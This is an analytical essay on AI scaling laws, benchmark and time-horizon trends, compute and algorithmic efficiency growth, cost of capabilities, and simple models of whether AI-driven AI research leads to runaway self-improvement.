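Fogelson and colleagues derive this S-shape from the scaling laws. Suppose an answer is 100 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If *L* is the reducible loss per token, the chance of a correct answer is roughly *e*<sup>−100*L*</sup>. As the loss halves repeatedly from 0.04, accuracy rises from 2% to 14%, 37%, 61%, 78%, 88% and 94%. Each step is the same proportional improvement in loss, but accuracy climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. This calculation assumes that tokens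 are independent, which real tokens aren't, but the shape resembles the curves that researchers fit to test scores.

The same arithmetic explains some apparent jumps in ability. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit sum right rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%. Its chance of getting the whole sum right rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. This looks like a sudden new ability on a test that marks only whole answers, but like steady improvement on a test that marks each digit. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2023 that many reported jumps depended on scoring rules of this kind, though the jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole sum to be right.

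When test scores are close to the maximum, the error rate is more informative than the score. Engineers often count reliability in nines, where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Progress on this scale needn't flatten, since the number of nines grows with the logarithm of compute. But if the error rate falls in proportion to the reducible loss, halving it takes about 90 times as much compute under the 2022 scaling law, and each extra nine takes about three million times as much.

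### A predicted wall

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (December 2025), Shukla predicted that each further tenfold increase in compute would add only one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Shukla treated a score of 90% as a stand-in for human-level general intelligence and concluded that scale alone was no longer the way to reach it.

The prediction comes from an S-shaped curve that Shukla anchored on two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, with a ceiling near 95%. Any such curve flattens as it nears its ceiling, so the flattening is an assumption of the method. The curve also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the 2022 study 0.34 is the exponent for parameters, and the exponent for compute is about 0.15.

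The figure of one or two points is only a summary. Elsewhere, Shukla gives gains of about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. The gain shrinks by a factor of about 3.6 each time. On a curve like that, the gap between the score and its ceiling shrinks by the same factor, so every tenfold increase in compute removes about 72% of the remaining avoidable errors. The same curve can therefore be read as a collapse in progress if we count points gained, as Shukla does, or as rapid progress if we count errors removed.

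MMLU-Pro can't measure further improvement in a model that already scores near the ceiling. We therefore can't infer from a two-point lead on the test whether one model can prove theorems that the other can't.

### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

Companies that train models with reinforcement learning have to guess from the early part of a run whether more training is worthwhile. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two formulas for making this guess. In one, the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles, without limit. In the other, the score follows an S-curve and levels off.

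Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 programming tasks. After 200 training steps, both formulas, one of them a straight line, matched the scores almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Scores from the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while scores from the mixed run began to level off and fell further and further below it.

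So a good fit to past results doesn't show whether a plateau is coming. Cheng and colleagues also explain that the formulas are hard to tell apart because, over a limited range, both closely approximate the same process, in which training makes a model choose successful strategies more often. A doubling of compute is a short range for comparing them, and forecasts about scaling often cover a factor of a thousand or more.

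Whether training appears to help can depend on the number of attempts allowed. In most of the mathematics tests, the trained model did better than the original with one attempt per problem but worse with 1,024. Training had apparently made it stop using some rare strategies that occasionally worked. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle, training instead raised success in both cases, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

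Ord adds that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning comes from longer answers. In one example, the trained model could make good use of a chain of thought about 30 times longer, and the extra length improved its score much more than training did at a fixed length. A chart of scores against training compute leaves out this computation, which the company pays for each time someone uses the model.

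### The length of task a model can complete

A percentage score stops being useful once models pass most of a test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes skilled people, which has no upper limit. Its original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR first found that the horizon of the best models doubled every seven months.

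Marcus reports in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the longest horizon had reached 16 hours by May 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview. He objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that reliability is the main weakness of these models. Horizons at 80% success are much shorter, at about four hours for Mythos Preview.

Ord found that a simple model fits METR's original data. The model assumes that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>, where *h* is its horizon. It completes half the tasks of length *h*, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long. This is the same exponential decline as in the earlier example of a 100-step task with no checks.

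Under this model, the horizon at 80% success is always 32% of the horizon at 50%, and the horizon at 99% is 1.4% of it. An agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would finish five-hour tasks 80% of the time and 14-minute tasks 99% of the time. Requiring a higher success rate would therefore shorten every horizon without changing how quickly it doubles.

Later results fit a constant failure rate less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success. A constant failure rate would then predict a horizon of 93 minutes at 80% success, but METR measured 27 minutes. One possible reason is that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty, so a model fails some short tasks and completes some long ones. For Mythos Preview, the same calculation predicts about five hours, reasonably close to the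 measured four.

Between those two models, the horizon grew a little over threefold at 50% success and about ninefold at 80%, so in this comparison progress was faster by Marcus's stricter standard. But both growth factors are very uncertain because METR has few long tasks. The margin of error for Opus 4.5 extended beyond 20 hours.

The horizon grows quickly partly because it is roughly the inverse of an error rate. An agent that fails on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, and one that fails on 0.1% has an even chance at 693 steps. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. Because the horizon has no upper limit, it can grow exponentially while the error rate falls towards zero by smaller and smaller amounts.

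Larger training runs alone don't seem to explain why the horizon doubles every seven months. If the failure rate fell in proportion to the reducible loss, doubling the horizon would take about 90 times the compute. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that increase would take 2.8 years. Longer chains of thought, reinforcement learning and better tools probably account for much of the difference. Marcus also credits tools such as code interpreters and programs that check the model's work.

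METR's tasks are neater than most real work because a program must be able to score them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the benchmark with figures on how staff at two AI companies use their own companies' models. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, Naam found that the models handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Forecasts based on METR's results were 41 and 33 times too high, respectively.

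A constant gap of that size, a factor of 33, would only delay the trend by about five doublings. More seriously, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. That is a short period at one company, and staff may give models harder work as the models improve. Still, the slower growth is a reason not to treat the benchmark's doubling time as the growth rate of useful work.

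### An index built from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests, so it can use new tests to measure progress as models reach the maximum score on old ones. A statistical program estimates a capability score for each model and a difficulty score for each test. A model's expected result on a test depends on the gap between the two scores, much as the expected result of a chess game depends on the gap between the players' ratings.

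Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the trend and 20 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's score a year earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, when the annual gain almost doubled. METR's time horizons began growing about 40% faster in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

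The size of an ECI point is arbitrary. Epoch AI's *capabilities index* also gives the pace in other units, as 0.6 a year, which it describes as the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Naam offers a more concrete conversion, in which five ECI points correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. Under this conversion, linear growth of 14 points a year means exponential growth in the horizon, which doubles every 4.3 months and grows about sevenfold a year.

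Research that Fogelson and colleagues cite found that an index of this type rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He added that the value of steady gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If each step on the index took ten times the compute and made the model ten times as valuable, value would grow in proportion to compute, even though the index would grow only logarithmically.

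Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that Altman assumes intelligence comes in equal steps. The objection is fair. The index shows that models pass harder tests, but it doesn't show that ten points are worth the same everywhere on the scale, so Altman's claim about value needs other evidence.

An annual gain is also a poor measure of the return on compute. If the index rose 14 points in a year in which training compute grew fivefold, better methods and data could have produced most of the rise. Anthropic's relatively small training runs suggest that this can happen. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic's McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of the recent improvement. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models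 have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

### Whether a lead in compute fades

If returns diminish, a company with far more chips might end up with hardly any advantage. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued this in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, using the 2022 scaling law. They compared a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who starts at $1,000 and multiplies the budget by about 3.6 each year. For both, better hardware and algorithms multiply what a dollar buys by about 3.9 a year.

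The table applies their formula.

| Years | Richer developer's lead in compute | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, growing budget | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 times | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 1.8 |
| 6 | about 2,100 times | 0.239 | 0.073 | 0.166 | 3.3 |
| 9 | about 94,000 times | 0.126 | 0.021 | 0.105 | 5.9 |

The difference in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the richer developer's lead in compute keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that cheap models will eventually approach the best ones. But the ratio in the last column keeps rising. If errors fall in proportion to the loss, the cheaper model makes 1.8 times as many errors as its rival after three years and 5.9 times as many after nine.

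Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts better. Their formula gives about 13 tokens after three years and 25 after nine. The models become harder to tell apart, but a sentence or two would still be enough after nine years.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which all three of them helped write a year later, limits the earlier conclusion to some measures. When a measure has an upper limit, both developers approach it and the gap between them closes. When it has no limit, the gap normally persists if the measure grows at least as fast as log log *C*, where *C* is compute. This is because if one developer's compute grows as *a*<sup>*t*</sup> and the other's as *b*<sup>*t*</sup>, the logarithms of their compute are *t* log *a* and *t* log *b*, which move steadily apart. Taking logarithms again leaves a constant difference.

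Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so in time a cheap model will serve this engineer nearly as well as an expensive one. The other wants an agent to work alone for as long as possible, and for this engineer the expensive model keeps its advantage.

Neither result predicts when a gap will close. Even on a measure with an upper limit, the lead grows at first and may last for years. The calculations also assume that developers who spend less soon get the best algorithms, which leading companies have good reason to keep secret. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among real models, the gap in MMLU-Pro scores between the best model and those in a fixed price range had narrowed considerably. But MMLU-Pro has an upper limit, so its scores would converge even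 if the models' abilities on long tasks were moving apart.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested returning to text prediction as the main measure of progress. He argued that tests become less useful over time, while loss, the model's prediction error, remains informative. He proposed that companies agree on limits for loss and other measures, and not pass a limit until they can better understand and monitor their models.

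Pachocki's evidence is that new abilities have appeared as loss fell. OpenAI says its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would reduce perplexity by only 7%. He doesn't know what those abilities will be, so falling loss may indicate that new abilities are coming without indicating which ones. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, remarked that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss.

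Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but an incomplete basis for a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. He compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The table shows the figures for OpenAI's models, from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

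| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The index rose less between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 130 to 140, at almost the same loss. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan warned that such a limit would be easy to game and might push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

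OpenAI had already conceded part of this, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss. The table also gives Pachocki some support. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, neither of which used long reasoning, loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by ten points. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's unreleased model from November also has a much lower loss and a clearly higher index than Fable 5.2. Loss is a reasonable guide to a model's capability after pretraining, but it poorly reflects the later gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

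These figures weaken any attempt to infer a limit on capability directly from scaling laws for loss. According to thezvi, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models learned to reason at length. Pachocki expects that as loss nears its irreducible level, smaller improvements in it will bring larger gains in ability.

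## Whether compute and efficiency can grow fast enough

If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, compute must keep multiplying for progress to stay steady. Companies can get more compute by spending more or by buying chips that do more per dollar. They can also find methods that reach the same result with less computation. A slowdown in one of these matters less if another speeds up.

### How fast the inputs have grown

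GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, according to Ord's essay for Forethought. Training compute therefore grew about 70-fold from each model to the next. OpenAI released GPT-3 a little over a year after GPT-2, but took almost three more years to release GPT-4. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, compute grew about 4.6-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of four- to fivefold annual growth up to 2024. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, which is fourfold growth a year. No larger run is publicly known, so the compute used in single training runs may have grown more slowly since then.

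Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's grew about threefold. In the same quarter, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped computing power equivalent to two million Nvidia H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

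Growth at this rate can't last long. Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year. If that quadrupled every year, it would reach $2.6 trillion in late 2029 and $41 trillion in late 2031, more than the United States economy currently produces in a year.

If spending stopped growing, compute would still increase because chips improve. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the hardware cost of computation falls by 30% a year, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year as the year before. If returns are logarithmic, that alone would produce about a quarter as much progress as fourfold annual growth in compute.

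Ord cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. If they kept doing so while spending stayed flat, progress would continue at almost 60% of its earlier pace. But this assumes that methods can keep improving at the same rate when compute hardly grows.

### Lower constants and better exponents

Ord thinks that better methods have lowered only the constant factor in the resources required, leaving the basic problem unchanged. Every level of quality now takes a third of the resources it did before, but the next level still takes the same multiple of the current one. He points out that computer scientists wouldn't be impressed by an exponential-time algorithm whose constant kept shrinking.

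That comparison is a little unfair. Theorists ignore constants because a fixed constant stops mattering once a problem is large enough. But a constant that shrinks threefold every year makes a further gain possible each year, just as growth in compute does. Better methods may also do more than Ord allows, because some of them change the exponent, which sets how quickly the required resources grow from one level to the next.

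In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out how much of past progress was of each kind. They started from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better methods made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Nobody had shown which methods were responsible.

They began with a small modern transformer and undid one improvement at a time, such as a newer optimiser or a better way of tracking word order. They then measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate effects, including that of switching to transformers from LSTMs (a common type of recurrent network), predicted a 21.7-fold reduction. The measured reduction was only 7.9-fold, because their effects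 partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for methods they didn't test, the total reduction at this small scale stayed below 100-fold, far less than 22,000-fold.

They found the missing progress when they varied the amount of compute. They trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers, and fitted a power law to the reducible loss. The exponent was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.089 for one without most of the improvements since 2017, so those improvements had mainly lowered the power law's constant, as Ord says. The LSTM's exponent was 0.067. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to get within 3.4 of the irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

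Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable training run in 2023. At that size, switching from LSTMs to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute between parameters and text as Hoffmann and colleagues advised reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and this saving also grows in larger runs. All the other improvements together contribute a factor of 2.6. The combined reduction is about 3,360-fold, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, perhaps because of better data or many small improvements that the study left out.

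The extrapolation covers several powers of ten, so these totals are rough. When the researchers made the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning, since few people have studied how to scale them. The finding that the gap widens with compute is more certain than any of the multipliers.

### Three further tenfold increases

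To see why the difference matters, suppose an old method has the LSTM's exponent of 0.067 and a reducible loss of 1.00 at today's compute budget. One new method lowers the constant, so it reaches any given loss with a third of the compute. Another is no better at today's budget but has the transformer's exponent of 0.093. The table shows each method's reducible loss as compute grows.

| Compute | Old method | Lower constant | Better exponent | Compute the better exponent saves |
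|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | none |
| 10 times | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 2.4-fold |
| 100 times | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 6-fold |
| 1,000 times | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 15-fold |

The lower constant reduces the compute needed by a factor of three in every row. The better exponent saves nothing at first, but after three tenfold increases in compute it saves a factor of 15, and a fourth would raise this to 36. Halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times the compute with the old exponent, whatever the constant, and about 1,700 times with the better one. Both factors are larger than those fitted to the Chinchilla experiments, which used different text and divided it into tokens differently.

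Ord is therefore right about most improvements but wrong about the most important one. Even with a better exponent, each further halving still multiplies the compute needed by a constant factor, though a smaller one. A better exponent also makes progress depend more on compute, because a company whose budget stays in the first row gains nothing from it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods may have reduced the compute needed only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring in the same time. They expect a limit on compute to slow algorithmic progress too.

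*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until developers have enough training compute to use it. If spending stayed flat, progress would then slow to about a quarter of its earlier pace, because only better chips would contribute. The estimate of almost 60% is therefore closer to an upper limit, unless the next improvements mostly lower the constant.

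A limit on compute could also cause researchers to miss good ideas. In the table, the method with the better exponent still has a slightly higher loss than the other method at ten times today's compute. A researcher who could run only small experiments might reject the method with the better exponent.

Even the usual estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, although the method stays the same. These models are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so their efficiency doesn't grow at all against that baseline. A high rate of past algorithmic progress therefore doesn't show that researchers are still finding better methods.

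### The falling price of a given score

Customers have seen very large savings. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science, chess and other puzzles. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent. (The scoring subtracts what guessing would achieve, so 75% means that 81.25% of the answers were right, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains.)

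The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

Prices can fall without costs falling, however. One reader objected that AI companies lose money, so investors pay for part of the discount. *The Price of Progress* offers a partial check because it examined open-weight models separately. Anyone can run these models, so the companies that offer them compete on price and can't charge much more than the hardware costs. Among the best-value open models, the price of a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and mathematics tests. After allowing for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a little over threefold a year to better methods. The margin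 of error is wide, from about 1.5 to 7 for the science test, but it excludes the possibility that subsidies explain the entire fall in price.

That study found an overall decline of between five- and tenfold a year, slower than Roodman and Bye found. It ended in November 2025, and only two of its three tests were among the five that Roodman and Bye used. To get the declines found in either study, a customer would have to switch to the cheapest suitable model as soon as it appears, which few do. Companies may also train models specifically for well-known tests.

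### The rising price of the best result

In the same period, the price of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The best models were larger and wrote much longer chains of thought. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on the science test improved only about half as fast when they held cost constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on tests of mathematics and programming.

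Costs can rise exponentially with difficulty even while prices fall quickly. Suppose each step up in difficulty always costs ten times as much as the one below, and every price falls 13-fold over a year. A customer with a fixed budget can then move up slightly more than one step a year. A company that wants to be two steps higher by the end of the year has to pay about eight times (100/13) as much as it pays now. The exponential claim is about how prices differ between steps at a given time, so a fall in the price of any one step, however fast, doesn't refute it.

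In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked the same question about long tasks. METR's time horizons leave out the cost of the tasks, so Ord used a METR chart that plots task length against the money spent on the attempt. A skilled person costs about $120 an hour regardless of task length. An agent's curve rises steeply and then flattens, so beyond some point extra spending hardly increases the length of the tasks the agent can complete.

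At their cheapest, Grok 4 cost 40 cents per hour of human work and o3 cost $40. Near the limits of their abilities, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. These prices are for attempts, half of which fail, so a completed task costs about twice as much even if the customer can recognise the failures.

Models that could complete longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but warns that the chart covers few models and that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates. If he is right, part of the growth in time horizons comes from spending more on each attempt, and the headline trend overstates what models can do at a worthwhile cost.

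How far METR's trend runs ahead of affordable use depends on how fast prices fall once a task becomes possible. If the 13-fold annual decline also applied to agents, work that cost $350 an hour would match the human rate of $120 after five months, and work that cost $3,500 an hour would take 16 months. So if the hourly cost of the longest possible tasks rose tenfold every year, affordable use would take about 23 months to advance as far as METR's trend does in 12. Practical progress would continue at about half the trend's speed.

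Costs may fall more slowly for agents than for test questions. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article noted that finished work also requires retries and a person to check the result, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly.

### When a better result is worth the cost

As Ord acknowledges, rising costs don't stop progress if the value of the results grows even faster. An AI system that could do more than half of all human work would be worth so much that a company might sensibly spend thousands of times more than anyone had before. If revenue grows faster than the resources used, each larger model brings a better return than the last, and companies will invest as much as they can.

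An agent's value may grow faster than the length of the tasks it can finish, which METR measures by how long they take people. A person charges twice as much for two hours' work as for one, but an agent that can finish a month's project alone may be worth far more than one that needs new instructions every day, because nobody has to divide up the work and check each part.

There is little direct evidence on how value grows. OpenAI published two charts showing its compute and revenue each roughly tripling every year, and presented the compute as the cause. Ord doubted this in an online discussion of his essays. The charts imply that revenue is almost exactly proportional to compute, even though OpenAI's uses of compute and its customers' needs both changed. He thinks it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. He also doubts that ten times the compute in one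 year would have brought ten times the revenue.

Even a huge reward would justify only a few more years of growth in spending. At fourfold a year, Anthropic's spending would grow from $40 billion to $2 trillion in 2.8 years and to $20 trillion in 4.5 years. A reward ten times larger therefore justifies only about 20 more months of growth. Electricity or chip production may run short before money does.

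### Dettmers and Fu on hardware

Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, expected slowing improvement in chips to end the growth sooner. A processor can calculate only with data that has reached it, and smaller circuits reduce the cost of arithmetic much faster than the cost of moving data. Dettmers argued that GPUs had stopped giving much more performance for the money by about 2018, and that they had since improved mainly through one-time changes, such as storing numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Without better chips to offset the rising cost of each gain, companies have to pay that cost themselves. In December 2025, he estimated that scaling had one or perhaps two years left. This limit would come from the cost of computation, whereas the latency wall limits how many chips can usefully share one training run.

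Dan Fu, who leads a team writing low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he pointed out that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that models answering questions often use less than 10%. He also argued that existing models reflect old hardware, because companies trained them before the newest clusters of over 100,000 GPUs came into use.

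Using idle capacity would increase useful compute, but only by a limited amount. Raising utilisation from 20% to 60% would triple useful compute, equivalent to about ten months of growth at fourfold a year. Raising it to 100% would be equivalent to 14 months. Low utilisation also partly supports Dettmers's argument, since chips often sit idle because they are waiting for data. Better software can reduce this waiting but not eliminate it.

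The two men disagree mainly about how many more doublings are available. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, describes the compute in a scaling law as "logical compute", the work the model needs regardless of how a machine carries it out. The physical resources required for that work depend on the hardware and software. Scaling can therefore continue as long as engineers keep finding ways to double efficiency, even if one kind of improvement runs out.

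AI hardware kept improving in 2026. Epoch AI found that the arithmetic capacity of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, while their capacity to run agents, which also depends on memory and on the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold. Most of this growth may come from making more chips, but that can't explain the difference between the two figures, because more chips of the same kind would raise both equally. The mix of chips became nearly 1.8 times better at running agents for each unit of arithmetic, so it improved most in the area where Dettmers saw the firmest barrier.

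Capabilities also kept improving. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 20 points in the year to November 2026. If Dettmers meant that the gains might end within one year, he was wrong, but his two-year period runs until December 2027. The index is also an imperfect test of his claim, because both better methods and more compute raise it.

### Ord's forecast of a slowdown

Ord made a more careful forecast in the same online discussion in February 2026. He expected "a bit of slowdown this year", though perhaps not much, and noticeable slowing from 2027. He thought that adding compute had driven much of AI progress since 2020 and that its effect would roughly halve, partly because companies were running out of high-quality text for pretraining.

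AI progress did not slow in 2026 on the broadest measure, the capabilities index. The 20-point gain was faster than the average of 14 points a year since September 2024, which is well above the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for models that don't reason at length. This counts against the small slowdown Ord expected in 2026, but his main prediction is about later years.

He had also given reasons why benchmark scores might keep rising for a while. Companies could pay for more computation per answer, and a test that ignores cost wouldn't reveal this. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can check, so it may improve test scores more than it improves other work. The evidence on other work is mixed. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest index scores, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of employees,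 but a single test can't show whether progress on such work is slowing.

The date of a slowdown depends on how quickly companies increase the compute they use for reinforcement learning. Ord estimated that this compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and about tenfold again after that. At fourfold growth a year, the hundredfold increase would take a little over three years, until 2029. At tenfold a year, it would take two, until early 2028. For progress to slow appreciably as early as 2027, companies would have to expand reinforcement learning much faster than they have been expanding their total spending, or the gains from it would have to shrink before the hundredfold increase was complete.

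## Whether AI that does AI research escapes the rising cost

Forecasts like Ord's treat research as work that companies do with people and chips. If AI systems do the research, every improvement also speeds up the search for the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that this feedback would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Naam, Walsh and Felten replied that it wouldn't if each improvement is sufficiently harder than the last.

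### A gain that shrinks each time

Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor 41% more intelligent than itself. That successor could add only another 19%, and the one after that 9%. These gains are factors of 2<sup>1/2</sup>, 2<sup>1/4</sup>, 2<sup>1/8</sup> and so on. The exponents of the whole series add up to 1, so all the gains together would only double the first AI's intelligence.

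Suppose the team has intelligence 1 and does 4 units of work per round, and that building an AI of level *L* takes *L*² units. In the first round, the team can build an AI of level 2. An AI of level *I* does 4*I* units per round, enough to build one of level 2√*I*, so the levels run 2, 2.83, 3.36 and so on towards 4. The ceiling is 4 because an AI of that level would do 16 units of work per round, just enough to build another AI of level 4.

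The arithmetic assumes that every generation gets one round of fixed length and starts from nothing. But an AI already has its own design to start from. Another version of the argument assumes that the new AI is only 70% as intelligent as its designer, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* raises the same objection there, that the designer could simply copy itself.

Suppose instead that the work accumulates, so that going from level 4 to level 5 takes only 25 − 16 = 9 units. Each further level takes more work than the last, but a more intelligent AI works faster, and the two effects cancel. Intelligence then rises by the same amount every round, without limit. If the total work needed is 2<sup>*I*</sup> instead of *I*², each level takes twice as much work as the one before. The AI's speed rises far more slowly, so growth becomes roughly logarithmic.

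The table starts from an AI of level 2. In the last two columns, the AI improves itself continuously.

| Rounds | Square cost, starting afresh | Square cost, work accumulates | Exponential cost, work accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 22 | 8 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 202 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 2,002 | 16 |

None of the columns shows runaway growth, so Naam was right that quadratically rising difficulty prevents it under these assumptions. However, the ceiling results only from discarding earlier work.

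The last column also assumes that an AI of level 12 works six times as fast as one of level 2. If each level doubled the AI's working speed instead, the extra speed would exactly offset the exponential cost, and the AI would gain levels at a steady pace. The outcome therefore depends on both how fast the cost rises and how much faster the AI works at each level.

### Other models of diminishing returns

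Walsh considered a system in which each improvement is half as large as the one before. If the first adds 50%, the next adds 25% of the original level, then 12.5%, and the system never more than doubles its original level. This limit depends on the gains halving, and Walsh offers no evidence that they would. If they shrank as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total gain would pass 100% after three generations and 400% after 82, and would keep growing without limit. Walsh also cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that researchers need more and more specialised knowledge to understand a natural system more deeply.

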